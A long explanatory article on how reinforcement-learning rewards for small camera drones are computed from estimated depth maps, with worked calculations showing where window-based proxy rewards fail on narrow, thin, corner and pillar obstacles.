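# Rewards built from camera distance estimates: how a drone trained to avoid obstacles can learn the wrong thing

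## What is a proxy reward, and why would a drone be given one?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a rule scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Engineers have used it to teach small drones to fly through corridors and furnished rooms without hitting anything. The scoring rule is hard to write for a cheap drone with a single camera, because nothing on board measures the distance to the nearest wall. Mostly between 2018 and 2020, researchers built systems that instead score the drone by how far away the objects ahead appear in its camera image. A long view usually means open space, but a drone that becomes very good at finding long views may still fly unsafely.

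### One drone, one step at a time

In *NAVREN-RL*, Anwar and Raychowdhury (2018) trained a low-cost Parrot quadcopter in a real hallway and a cluttered break-out room. At each step, the drone takes a picture and chooses one of three actions: fly forward 0.25 metres, turn left 45 degrees, or turn right 45 degrees. After acting, it takes another picture, and a program computes the reward, a single number. The drone then uses the new picture to choose its next action.

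The learned rule that maps what the drone sees to what it does is the policy, in this case a neural network. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the example of a drone low on battery to show why future rewards matter. The drone earns more immediately by staying put, but more in the end by flying off to recharge.

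To choose well now, the policy needs a forecast of the return. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ on seeing picture $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. Anwar and Raychowdhury's network learns it from a rule that ties each step to the next, where $s'$ is the next picture:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

As an invented example, suppose flying forward earns 0.5 now but leaves the drone so close to a wall that any next action earns −1, while turning earns 0.2 now and 0.8 on the next step. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the two-step value of flying forward is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and that of turning is 0.2 + 0.72 = 0.92. A policy that picks the action with the higher Q-value would therefore turn.

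In these equations, walls and collisions affect learning only through $r$, and training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour collects more $r$.

### Two demands that are hard to measure

The true objective is what the designer wants, which is for the drone to cover ground without colliding. Both parts are necessary, because a drone parked on the floor never collides, and one that only flies straight covers ground until it hits a wall. Anwar and Raychowdhury checked for both when they tested their finished drone. They ended a flight when the drone hit something or when it hovered, turning left and right, for ten steps without moving forward.

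In a simulator, a designer can write both demands into the reward. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Monocular Vision based Obstacle Avoidance through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did so for a wheeled robot. Each step earned $v\cos(\omega)\,\delta t$, where $v$ is forward speed, $\omega$ is the turning rate and $\delta t$ is 0.2 seconds. A collision gave a reward of −10 and ended the episode (a single training run). By this formula, a step straight ahead at the robot's top speed of 0.4 metres per second earns 0.08, so one collision cancels the reward from 125 such steps, or 25 seconds of driving. The simulator supplies the exact speed and moment of contact.

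A real drone has no such source. Anwar and Raychowdhury list the difficulties. The drone doesn't have its position or its clearance (the real distance between its body and the nearest obstacle), and extra sensors would add weight and computation. Learning from collisions damages the drone and the room, and after each collision the drone has to get back to a sensible starting place. Real flight also yields little data. Their hallway policy learned from 3,000 data points, 700 of which came from a human pilot's flying.

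Training in simulation happens on a much larger scale. Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026), in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, ran 2,048 simulated drones side by side in the first stage of training and collected 49,152 steps per round for 10,000 rounds, or roughly 490 million steps. Bista writes that a drone "cannot freely crash thousands of times in the real world".

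Anwar and Raychowdhury describe an earlier project that collected 11,500 videos of crashes and trained a network to sort pictures into "crash" and "no crash". But as a reward, a crash is a sparse signal, even for a designer willing to pay for the repairs. It comes once, at the end of a flight, and carries no information about a near miss thirty steps earlier. It also becomes rarer as the drone improves. Distance covered is hard to reward too, because satellite positioning is unreliable indoors and the drone cannot simply look up how far it has moved. The designer needs a number that can be computed at every step from the camera the drone already carries.

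### Distance from a single picture

An ordinary picture does not contain distance. If an object of real height $H$ takes up height $h$ in the image, and the camera's focal length is $f$, the object stands at distance

$$Z = \frac{f}{h}H$$

as van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, write it. The picture supplies $h$ and the camera supplies $f$, but nothing supplies $H$. A chair one metre high at four metres and a doll's chair 25 centimetres high at one metre come out the same size. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason: scenes of different scale can produce identical pictures.

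Neural networks get around this by learning what scenes usually look like. In the most direct method, engineers train a network on many pictures, each paired with a depth map, an image in which every pixel holds a distance from the camera, supplied by sensors or a simulator. Training adjusts the network's settings until its output is close to the supplied maps. The network can then produce a depth map for a new picture. The distances in that map are called estimated depth because they are predicted from an ordinary picture, not measured.

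The network learns a set of cues in training. Distant objects look smaller and sit closer to the horizon, distant textures look finer, parallel lines converge, and near things hide far things. It is hard to tell from outside which of these a particular network uses. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street scenes and measured how one network, MonoDepth, responded. Changing only a car's size had no effect on its estimated distance, but changing only its vertical position in the picture shifted the estimate. The vertical position cue depends on the camera's height and tilt, which hardly vary on a car but vary constantly on a drone. This result concerns a single network from some years ago. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 vision models and found that human-like cues emerge in the more recent and larger ones.

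Liu and colleagues also distinguish metric depth, which is in real units such as metres, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift. If a relative map $D$ is valid, so is $\alpha D + \beta$ for any positive $\alpha$. A relative map can show that the left side of a room is more open than the right, but not whether the wall ahead is half a metre or two metres away. Singh, Duba and Rajalakshmi (2025), in *Deep RL-based Autonomous Navigation of Micro Aerial Vehicles*, hold that relative depth is enough for steering a drone. That is plausible for choosing a direction, but a drone that must stop half a metre from an obstacle needs metric depth.

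There are other ways to get distance, each with a price:

- A stereo camera takes two pictures from lenses a known distance apart and computes depth from how far each point shifts between them (the shift equals lens spacing times focal length divided by distance, in the formula that Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, use), but it needs precise calibration and a suitable spacing, as *Look to Locate* (2025) notes.
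- LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, gives accurate depth at long range "at added weight and power", in the words of *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026).
- A simulator holds the position of every surface and can return exact distances, though only for rooms that exist inside it.

### Rewarding the view ahead

The designer of a small real drone has a camera, a network that estimates distances from its images, and no good way to reward safe travel directly. The obvious alternative is to reward the estimated distance ahead, as Anwar and Raychowdhury did using a few regions of the depth map. The drone receives this reward at every step, and the reward shrinks as the drone approaches a wall, before any collision. It is a proxy reward, the number that training maximises in place of the true objective.

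A proxy can be inaccurate without doing harm. Suppose the reward were just the estimated distance ahead, and the network doubled every distance. Every reward would be wrong, but the returns of all behaviours would double, so the best behaviour would still score highest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, defines reward misspecification as a proxy's failure to rank outcomes as the true objective does. Training searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, so for a drone a mismatch matters only if it changes which behaviour scores highest, as doubling only the distances to white walls could.

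A proxy reward can lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while doing worse on the true objective. A drone that scores badly on both is badly trained, but it isn't reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) summarises the strictest way to rule hacking out, a definition from Skalse and colleagues. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This is a demanding standard for a reward based on distances estimated from camera images.

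"Worse" also needs a point of comparison, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed seems a good proxy. But a policy optimised for average speed did worse on the true reward than typical human driving, because the correlation held only for the way people normally drive. Similarly, a designer who watches a careful pilot fly a drone down a corridor will see long views and safe flight go together, but will learn little about a policy trained to get long views by any means its three actions allow.

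### Depth as input and depth as reward

A drone's training can use estimated depth as part of the policy's input or as part of the reward calculation. Papers that differ in this way often look alike at first.

| System | What the policy receives | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2017 | Estimated depth | Simulator: speed and collisions |
| Anwar and Raychowdhury, 2018 | The raw picture | Estimated depth |
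| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Estimated depth | The depth image, plus a collision penalty |
| Nascivera and colleagues, 2026 | Raw picture, goal photograph, last command | Simulator: exact position and geometry |

If the depth network places a wall much too far away and the depth map is only an input to the policy, the drone may fly at the wall. During training in a simulator, it then hits the wall and loses 10 points. The reward still penalizes the crash despite the depth error, so the learning algorithm has a reason to make the policy more cautious about similar images. Xie and colleagues relied on this when they added noise and blur to the simulator's clean depth images during training. They found this step critical for getting the policy to work on a real robot, where the estimated depth was very inaccurate.

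Recent systems suggest that a policy can tolerate a fair amount of input error. In *Omni-IGN* (2026), a drone whose safety layer uses estimated depth reached its goal in 86 of 90 flights, with a mean depth error of 0.14 metres and a worst error of 1.13 metres. All four failures were side collisions caused by the limited field of view. In simulation, the ground robot in *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (2026) did better with estimated depth than the LiDAR-based policy used to train it, because the flat laser scan missed obstacles above and below its plane.

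If the same mistake occurs in the reward, the drone earns a high score for facing a nearby wall. More training makes the policy better at finding walls that cause this mistake, and no other part of the reward offsets the high score. In Anwar and Raychowdhury's system, even the crash penalty depended on estimated depth. The error changes what the drone learns to pursue, and fitting a perfect sensor after training would not undo that.

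Designers who train in simulation can avoid the problem by basing the reward on exact distances instead of estimates. Nascivera and colleagues use exact rendered depth to compute the reward, but the policy never receives it. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025) penalise their simulated drone according to its exact distance from the nearest obstacle and guide it towards a goal along precomputed routes. In flight, the policy receives only depth images, the drone's own motion and the target. Their real drone flew 589 metres over 20 flights without a collision.

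The 2025 system of Singh and colleagues still uses the older arrangement. The depth image is the policy's input and also determines the reward, which is $100/d$, where $d$ is the distance in the image from the centre of the picture to the centre of the free space. A collision subtracts 10. Assuming $d$ is measured in pixels, a single step with the free space centred ten pixels from the middle of the picture adds 10, enough to offset a collision. If the network estimated a near wall to be far away, the wall would count as free space in both the policy's input and the reward, and the drone would get its highest rewards by pointing straight at the wall until it hit.

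## How is a reward computed from depth in image windows?

Anwar and Raychowdhury published the reward for their 2018 system, NAVREN-RL, as a short program. The drone sends each camera picture to a workstation, where an existing depth network turns it into a depth map. The program reduces the map to three distances and combines them into one number, the proxy reward. Later designs mostly follow these steps, changing one or two.

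### From a depth map to three distances

The program places three windows on the depth map, at the left, centre and right. It estimates the distance to the closest obstacle in each window by averaging the smallest n% of the depth values there. A single wrong pixel could ruin the estimate if the program used only the smallest value, and a distant background could hide a near obstacle if it averaged the whole window.

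Anwar and Raychowdhury choose n to suit the room, using a lower value where they expect narrow obstacles. For example, suppose a window has 10,000 pixels, and a pole one metre away covers 200 of them in front of a wall at four metres. With n at 2, the program averages only the 200 pole pixels and gets one metre. With n at 10, it averages the 200 pole pixels with 800 wall pixels and gets 3.4 metres.

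The windows also change size with the scene. Their height and width are

$$\frac{[H, W]}{0.75 \times \text{global depth} + 0.5}$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the picture and the global depth is the depth of the scene as a whole. Anwar and Raychowdhury found this relationship by experiment. Their reasoning is that objects in a deep scene stand farther apart. By calculation, a global depth of 2 gives a window half as high and half as wide as the picture, which covers a quarter of its area. At a global depth of 6 the window covers only 4%.

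The three windows get larger as the global depth falls. They fit side by side only if each takes up at most a third of the picture's width, which requires a global depth of at least 3.3. In a closer scene they overlap or run past the edge, so the same chair can count in two windows. Below a global depth of about 0.67, a window would be larger than the picture. The reading for an obstacle also depends on what lies behind it. For example, opening a door at the far end of a room raises the global depth and shrinks all three windows.

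### From three distances to one reward

Let $d^l$, $d^c$ and $d^r$ be the distances read from the left, centre and right windows. Let $s$ be the picture before the action and $s'$ the picture after it. The reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} d^c(s') & \text{after flying forward} \\ d^c(s') + \alpha\,[d^l(s) - d^r(s)] & \text{after turning left} \\ d^c(s') + \alpha\,[d^r(s) - d^l(s)] & \text{after turning right} \end{cases}$$

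with one exception. If $d^c(s')$ is below a threshold, the program discards the result and sets the reward to −1. This is a virtual crash: the episode ends because the centre window reads too low, with no contact.

The side distances come from the picture before the action and show which side was more open when the drone chose its action. The centre distance comes from the picture after the action and shows what the drone faces as a result. The weight $\alpha$ is 1/3, so a difference between the sides counts a third as much as the same distance straight ahead.

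Before applying the formula, the program scales the distances from metres to values between 0 and $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is 0.75. The highest possible reward is for a turn from a blocked side to a fully open one. If $D$ is the largest scaled distance, that reward is $D + \alpha D$, and setting it to 1 gives the upper limit, $D = 1/(1+\alpha)$.

Anwar and Raychowdhury describe the reward as ranging from −1 to 1, but by calculation only a virtual crash gives a reward near −1. Without a crash, the lowest reward is about −0.23, which the drone gets when it turns away from a fully open side toward a blocked one and the centre distance ends up just above the threshold. The reward for forward flight is at most 0.75 because it has no side term.

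### One position, three actions

In an invented example, the drone reads four metres in the left window, two in the centre and one on the right. If the scale runs evenly from 0 at no distance to 0.75 at ten metres, each metre is worth 0.075, and the three readings become 0.300, 0.150 and 0.075. The example also assumes that a 45-degree turn brings whatever was in the side window into the centre.

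| Action | Centre distance afterwards | Side term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward 0.25 m | 1.75 m, scaled to 0.131 | None | 0.131 |
| Left 45° | 4 m, scaled to 0.300 | (0.300 − 0.075)/3 = 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Right 45° | 1 m, scaled to 0.075 | (0.075 − 0.300)/3 = −0.075 | 0 |

Turning left earns the highest reward. The open space on the left counts twice, first in the comparison of the two sides and then as the view ahead after the turn. Turning left would still have earned the most without the side term, but by a smaller margin. If the obstacle on the right had been 20 centimetres away, turning right would have brought it into the centre window at a scaled distance of 0.015. This is below NAVREN-RL's threshold of 0.02, so the reward would have been −1.

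The reward for flying forward depends only on the centre window. If the right-hand reading in the example fell from one metre to ten centimetres, flying forward would still earn 0.131. The virtual crash also depends only on the centre window, so an obstacle beside the drone can't trigger it. The side windows affect the reward only when the drone turns, and then only through the difference between their readings. The side term is zero whether the drone has 30 centimetres or three metres on each side.

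The formula also has no term for distance covered. When the drone flies 0.25 metres forward, its reward is based on the view from the new position. If it is facing a wall, the step slightly lowers the depth reading.

### After a virtual crash

The threshold of 0.02 presumably applies to the scaled distances, because two centimetres would leave the drone far too little room to stop. On the example's scale, it is about 27 centimetres, or roughly one forward step.

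After a virtual crash, the drone undoes its last action, whereas in a simulator it could return to a starting point. It turns right if a left turn led to the crash, or flies backwards if a forward step did, although backward flight isn't among the three actions the policy can choose. It continues until the estimated depth in the centre window reaches a separate recovery threshold. A new episode then starts from that position, and its first action can't be the one that caused the crash.

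The program adds extra training records after each virtual crash. If the drone is already too close to something, flying forward would bring it closer, so the program adds a record in which forward flight from the current picture earns −1. After a crash caused by a turn, it adds similar records for the pictures that the drone passes on its way back. The drone never flew these steps. Their −1 rewards assume that the obstacle is really there, an assumption based on the depth network's estimate for the centre window.

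The same formula also scores the human pilot's steps. The network trains on these steps before the drone flies alone. They stay in the memory from which later training draws random batches, so that the network does not forget them. In the cluttered room, the pilot contributed 600 steps and the drone 1,400.

While the drone flies itself, the program stores each new step and its reward in the same memory. One copy of the network trains continuously, and a second copy, which changes only at intervals, estimates future return. This reduces the overestimates that Q-learning tends to produce. The program also clips Q-values to between −1 and 1. The policy works from raw pictures, so the depth network isn't needed after training.

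### The same idea in simulated rooms

The next step was to move training into a simulator. In *Autonomous Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Constraint Edge Nodes*, Anwar and Raychowdhury (2019) built furnished rooms and corridors in the Unreal game engine and trained the network there for 150,000 steps at a time. They describe the reward only in words, as high when the drone moves to avoid an obstacle and low when it moves closer. Their training program passes the drone's position to the reward function along with the camera images, so the reward may have used more than the images.

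The actions changed more visibly. The program divides the picture into a grid of five by five cells, and the drone picks a cell and flies half a metre towards it. All 25 actions move the drone forward, so it can no longer turn on the spot. But when Anwar and Raychowdhury moved the system to a real DJI Tello drone, they went back to virtual crashes and to three actions, two of which turn the drone on the spot.

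The simulation platform, PEDRA, became available to other researchers. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021), here called the fault-tolerance study, used it with 25 actions, no destination and a reward for staying away from obstacles. PEDRA users set the crash threshold in a configuration file. The documentation page *Provided Algorithms* defines this setting as "the average depth below which the drone is considered crashed" and gives 0.8 and 1.3 as possible values.

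The definition does not specify which pixels go into the "average", and the choice could make a large difference. Suppose a cabinet half a metre away fills half of a window and a wall four metres away fills the rest. The average over the whole window is 2.25 metres, well above either threshold, so the drone would not count as having crashed. The average over the nearest 10% of pixels is 0.5 metres, which is below both thresholds. An average over only the nearest pixels would behave like NAVREN-RL's.

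In *Autonomous quadrotor obstacle avoidance based on dueling double deep recurrent Q-learning*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2020) use a simpler reward, which is just the distance to the nearest obstacle. If that distance falls below 0.5, the reward is −1 and the episode ends. They do not specify whether the distance comes from their depth network or from the simulator. All five actions fly the drone forward at two metres per second, so it moves whether or not movement is rewarded. With 0.4 seconds between actions, it covers 0.8 metres per step. If the threshold is in metres, a drone flying straight at a wall could go from a reading above the threshold to hitting the wall within one step.

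Thomas, Olshanskyi and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable UAV Collision Avoidance using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the smallest depth $\beta$ in a centre window that spans 20% of the picture's width and height, or 4% of its area. A simulated depth camera supplies the distances. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 3 + \beta/5 & \text{if } \beta > 3 \\ -3/(\beta + 0.5) & \text{if } \beta < 3 \\ -10 & \text{on collision} \end{cases}$$

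This reward drops sharply between distances of 3.1 and 2.9, from a calculated 3.62 to −0.88. Above 3.1, extra distance adds little, and a distance of 10 earns 5. By contrast, NAVREN-RL's reward for forward flight is proportional to the distance until the virtual crash. Thomas and colleagues also made every action move the drone forward, after an earlier version had collected rewards by rotating on the spot.

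Using the smallest value can penalize the drone even when it is far from walls or beams. In tests with simulated falling leaves, leaves near the camera produced low depth readings and negative rewards.

### A reward for centring the free space

Singh and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad use depth differently. Their program applies a threshold to the depth image and treats the far parts of the scene as free space. The reward is $100/d$, with −10 for a collision, where $d$ is the distance between the centre of the free space and the centre of the image.

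In this formula $d$ is a distance across the picture. It measures how well the drone's nose lines up with the free space, and it contains no information about how many metres lie ahead once a pixel has passed the threshold. As the alignment improves, $d$ shrinks and the reward grows without limit:

| $d$ | Reward for one step | Collisions at −10 that it would offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.2 |
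| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

These are calculations from the formula. Singh and colleagues state no upper limit on the reward and give no value for perfect alignment, where $d$ is zero and the formula is undefined. Any working program must handle that case, perhaps with a cap.

They do not give the unit of $d$ either. Their network receives depth images of 128 by 128 pixels. If $d$ is in pixels of that image, it cannot exceed about 91, the distance from the centre to a corner, so even the worst-aligned step gives a reward of 1.1, and ten such steps outweigh the penalty for a collision. If $d$ is a fraction of the picture's width, every step gives a reward of at least 141, and the penalty is negligible by comparison.

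Singh and colleagues report an average return that peaks at about 800, so the −10 for a collision is little more than 1% of that peak. If a collision ends the episode, the drone also loses all the rewards it would have earned later, and that loss would discourage collisions much more than the −10.

Adding 1 to the denominator would keep the reward from growing without limit. *Vision-Based Mobile Robotics Obstacle Avoidance With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this in a similar term for a ground robot, $(1/(c_d+1))^2$, where $c_d$ is the difference between the summed distances on the left and right. The term can't exceed 1, however well the robot centres itself. The robot also earns $\tfrac{1}{2}v\cos(\omega)$ for forward speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$, which encourages it to keep moving.

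Even with a cap, the program still needs a rule for finding the centre of the free space. If it averages the positions of all the far pixels, a pillar in the middle of the view with open space on both sides causes a problem. The centre falls on the pillar, and the drone earns its highest reward for pointing at it.

### A penalty for the nearest thing in view

A long view earns more in most of the designs so far. Zhuang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Policy Learning for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance with Causal Feature Selection*, use depth only to penalise closeness. They train groups of simulated drones to fly to separate targets, and each drone's depth camera supplies $d_{\min}$, the smallest depth anywhere in the picture. The penalty is

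$$\omega_{\text{avoid}} \cdot \max(d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\min},\, 0)$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is a chosen safe distance and $\omega_{\text{avoid}}$ is a weight, which has to be negative for the term to work as a penalty. Zhuang and colleagues do not give its value. For an invented safe distance of two metres, an object at 1.5 metres gives 0.5 times the weight, and an object at half a metre gives 1.5 times the weight. At two metres or more the penalty is zero. A drone facing a wall three metres away therefore does as well on this term as one facing a thirty-metre corridor, and gains nothing by searching for longer views.

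Since the minimum covers the whole picture, an object at the left edge counts as much as one straight ahead. This fixes one weakness of the centre window, at least for objects the camera can see. But a drone may also incur the penalty while flying well through a narrow doorway, so another part of the reward has to make the passage worthwhile. Here, that is a reward for progress, proportional to how much closer the drone gets to its target. Each drone also earns a bonus for arriving within half a metre of the target. Collisions in the simulator carry a separate penalty.

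In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a penalty of nearly the same shape. But like Lee and colleagues, they compute it from exact distances in the simulator, so it also covers obstacles behind the drone. The penalty starts at three metres, and coming within 1.25 metres of an obstacle counts as a crash. The drone also earns rewards for approaching its goal and for flying towards it.

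The obstacle penalty is tiny compared with the reward of 2.0 for reaching the goal. By calculation, it is less than 0.0002 per step just before a crash, and less than 0.1 in total over the longest possible flight. Running out of time gives a reward of −1.0. A crash gives a reward of 0.08, as printed in the paper, so the real penalty for crashing is losing the chance to earn the 2.0.

*MAD* (2026), another recent quadrotor system, likewise combines a collision term with terms for velocity and position. It calculates the drone's approach and avoidance separately for each obstacle, so a clear view in one direction does not count as safety in another.

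The table below compares the main designs. "Movement" means a reward term for speed or progress, not a set of actions that forces the drone to fly forward.

| Design | Source of the distance | How it summarises the pixels | What counts as a crash | Is movement rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and Raychowdhury, 2018 | Estimated depth | Mean of the smallest n% in each of three windows | Centre window below 0.02 | No |
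| Ou and colleagues, 2020 | Estimated depth or simulator (unspecified) | Nearest distance | Nearest distance below 0.5 | No, but every action flies forward |
| PEDRA | Depth in simulated rooms | Average depth | Average below a set value, such as 0.8 or 1.3 | No movement term in the settings |
| Thomas and colleagues, 2021 | Simulated depth camera | Smallest value in a centre window | Collision in the simulator, ignoring minor brushes | No, but every action flies forward |
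| Zhuang and colleagues, 2024 | Simulated depth camera | Smallest value in the whole picture | Collision in the simulator | Yes, progress to a target |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Estimated depth | Centre of the far pixels | Collision | No |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Exact distances in the simulator | Uses no pixels | Any obstacle within 1.25 m | Yes, progress and speed towards a goal |

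## What do the windows leave out, even when every distance is exact?

Even if every pixel of the depth map held the exact distance, a reward computed from windows could still be high while the drone flies into something, because the reward uses only part of the map and has no term for the drone's width. Most of the failures below are calculated from the published formulas, not taken from reported crashes. Anwar and Raychowdhury report how far their drone flew before each flight failed, but they do not sort the failures by cause.

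### Obstacles beside the centre window

At distance $Z$, a camera with a horizontal viewing angle $F$ covers a strip $2Z\tan(F/2)$ wide. The centre window takes a fraction $1/k$ of that width, where $k$ is 0.75 times the global depth plus 0.5. A drone of half-width $b$ flying straight ahead needs a strip $2b$ wide. By calculation, the window is narrower than the drone at any distance below

$$Z = \frac{k\,b}{\tan(F/2)}$$

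In round numbers, a global depth of 6 metres makes $k$ equal to 5. If $F$ is 90° and $b$ is 0.26 metres, the limit is 1.3 metres. One metre ahead, the window reaches 20 centimetres to either side of the flight line, but the drone needs 26, so an obstacle 23 centimetres to the side is in the drone's path but outside the window.

The figures for the real drone are slightly worse. Anwar and Raychowdhury flew a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which is 51.5 centimetres wide with its indoor hull, according to Parrot's *Technical Specification*. The outdoor hull is narrower, but the *AR.Drone Developer Guide* (Piskorski, Brulez and colleagues, 2012) requires the external bumpers for indoor flight. Parrot's 90° figure for the camera is the diagonal angle, which works out at 82° horizontally for a 1280 by 720 pixel picture and a lens without distortion. The limit then rises to 1.48 metres, and one metre ahead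 the window reaches only 17 centimetres to either side.

The table repeats the calculation for other scenes, with the global depth in metres.

| Global depth | Window's share of picture width | Window's width one metre ahead | Window narrower than the drone below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 50% | 87 cm | 0.59 m |
| 4 m | 29% | 50 cm | 1.03 m |
| 6 m | 20% | 35 cm | 1.48 m |
| 10 m | 12.5% | 22 cm | 2.36 m |

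The problem is worst in deep, open scenes, where the formula shrinks the window most.

The drone can even earn more by getting closer to such an obstacle. For example, the near edge of a chair might be 20 centimetres to the right of the flight line, in a scene with a global depth of 6 metres and a wall four metres behind the chair. With $n$ at 2, the centre window reads 1.25 metres when the chair is 1.25 metres away. After the drone flies one step forward, the chair is outside the window, which now reads five metres, the distance to the wall. On the invented scale of the earlier example, where each metre counts for 0.075, the reading rises from 0.094 to 0.375. The next three steps earn between 0.32 and 0.36 each, and on the fourth the hull hits the chair. No virtual crash interrupts the flight, and the side windows don't affect the reward for flying forward.

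A designer could avoid this by selecting pixels by their position in space. A point that appears $u$ columns from the middle of the picture, at depth $Z$, lies $Zu/f$ to the side, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The program can take the nearest point whose sideways position is within the drone's half-width plus a margin. This requires depth in real units and a calibrated camera. It also stops working closer than about 30 centimetres, where the AR.Drone is wider than the camera's view.

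Using the smallest depth in the whole picture, as Zhuang and colleagues do, is simpler but includes surfaces that are not in the drone's way. At a height of one metre, the AR.Drone's level camera would have the floor in view from about two metres ahead, so the smallest depth could never exceed about two metres, however long the corridor.

### Thin obstacles

Averaging can hide an obstacle inside the window. In the earlier example, a pole one metre away fills 2% of the window. Moving the wall behind it from four metres to five would raise the average of the nearest 10% of pixels from 3.4 metres to 4.2.

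At a global depth of 6 metres, this pole would be about 7 millimetres thick, like a thin metal rod or a taut cable. It fills more of the window as the drone approaches, but if the window keeps its size, the reading is still 2.9 metres when the rod is half a metre away and 1.05 metres when it is 25 centimetres away. The crash threshold on the example's scale is 27 centimetres, so the drone can hit the rod without triggering a virtual crash.

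Lowering $n$, as Anwar and Raychowdhury do, requires knowing the room in advance. Using the smallest depth instead of a mean would detect the rod as soon as it covered a single pixel. With exact distances, this has few drawbacks other than penalties for harmless objects, such as the falling leaves in Thomas and colleagues' tests.

Another remedy is to widen obstacles in the depth map before anything else uses it. *Depth Transfer* (Yu, De Wagter and de Croon, 2025) replaces each pixel with the smallest depth in its neighbourhood, so every near object grows by a few pixels on each side. In simulation, with ten flights on each of 24 maps, the success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.2% with a standard image encoder (the network that compresses the depth map for the policy) and from 59.6% to 71.7% with a better one.

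Yu and colleagues widened obstacles in the policy's input rather than in a reward, but the same step could be applied before a window calculation. In a picture 640 pixels wide, the 7-millimetre rod covers about 2.6 pixels at one metre. A neighbourhood of 11 by 11 pixels would widen it to 12.6 pixels, and the reading would fall from 4.2 metres to 1.1.

Widening obstacles makes gaps look narrower, especially distant ones. Five pixels correspond to 1.4 centimetres at one metre but nearly 7 centimetres at five metres, so a doorway five metres away would look about 14 centimetres narrower than it is. The widening is also too small to account for the drone's own size. At one metre, growing an obstacle by the AR.Drone's half-width would take about 95 pixels on each side.

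### A pillar between two gaps

With Singh and colleagues' reward, $100/d$, averaging the positions of all far pixels can put the centre of the free space on a pillar.

Suppose the depth image is 128 pixels wide, with one gap from column 10 to column 50, another from column 78 to column 118, and a pillar between them. The average position of the gap pixels is column 64, the middle of both the image and the pillar. A drone that faces the pillar with an alignment error of one pixel earns a reward of 100.

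If the drone turns to face the left gap, the whole picture shifts by about 34 columns. Part of the right gap is still in view and moves the average to column 80. Then $d$ is 16, and the drone gets a reward of 6.25 for facing a gap it could fly through. If it flies towards the pillar instead, the gaps move apart evenly and the average stays in the middle. Even if the right gap were half as wide as the left, with the same centre, the average would still be on the pillar, at column 53.

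A program could treat each connected patch of far pixels separately and use the centre of the largest. This would put the target inside a gap, at least if the gap had a simple shape. But if two gaps were nearly equal in size, a slight movement could switch the target from one to the other, and the drone might waver in front of the pillar.

### Corners

The view into a corner is deeper than the view of either wall. If a drone faces the corner of a rectangular room from two metres away, midway between the walls, each wall is only 1.41 metres from it. In the AR.Drone's picture, the depth falls from two metres in the middle to 1.07 metres at the edges, so a drone that steers towards the deepest part of the picture will fly into the corner.

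Singla, Padakandla and Bhatnagar (2018) describe this behaviour in *Memory-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* and call such cases very common. They say the depth map shows more space in front than at the sides, so the drone keeps going and crashes into the wall. They blame the camera's narrow view and the lack of any memory of earlier pictures.

The calculation for a depth reward supports part of this explanation. With a very narrow centre window, flying one step towards the corner gives a reading of 1.75 metres, while turning 45 degrees gives 1.41. A drone that considered only the next reward would fly on until the corner was about 85 centimetres away. But after three turns in the same direction, it would be looking along a wall into the open room. A policy that maximises the return should therefore turn away much earlier if it can predict that long view, which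 is hard to do from one picture that shows only two walls meeting.

Singla and colleagues gave their policy the last ten depth maps and a network that learns how much weight to give each, but they did not change the reward. The reward depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle, minus the drone's radius of 0.292 metres. It stops rising at 1.5 metres, so a longer view adds nothing to it. In six simulated environments, with 200 flights in each, the drone with memory lasted 14% to 70% more steps before a collision than one that used a single depth map.

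The largest gain, from 384 steps to 652, came in a small enclosed area with poles. Results varied widely between flights, and the smallest gain, from 286 to 326, is well within that variation. Singla and colleagues do not count corner crashes separately, so we can't attribute the improvement to fewer corner crashes alone.

### Obstacles that have left the picture

Memory also matters because a single turn can put an obstacle out of view. The AR.Drone's camera covers about 41 degrees to each side of straight ahead, and the drone turns in steps of 45 degrees, so one turn can move a pole from the middle of the picture to just outside it.

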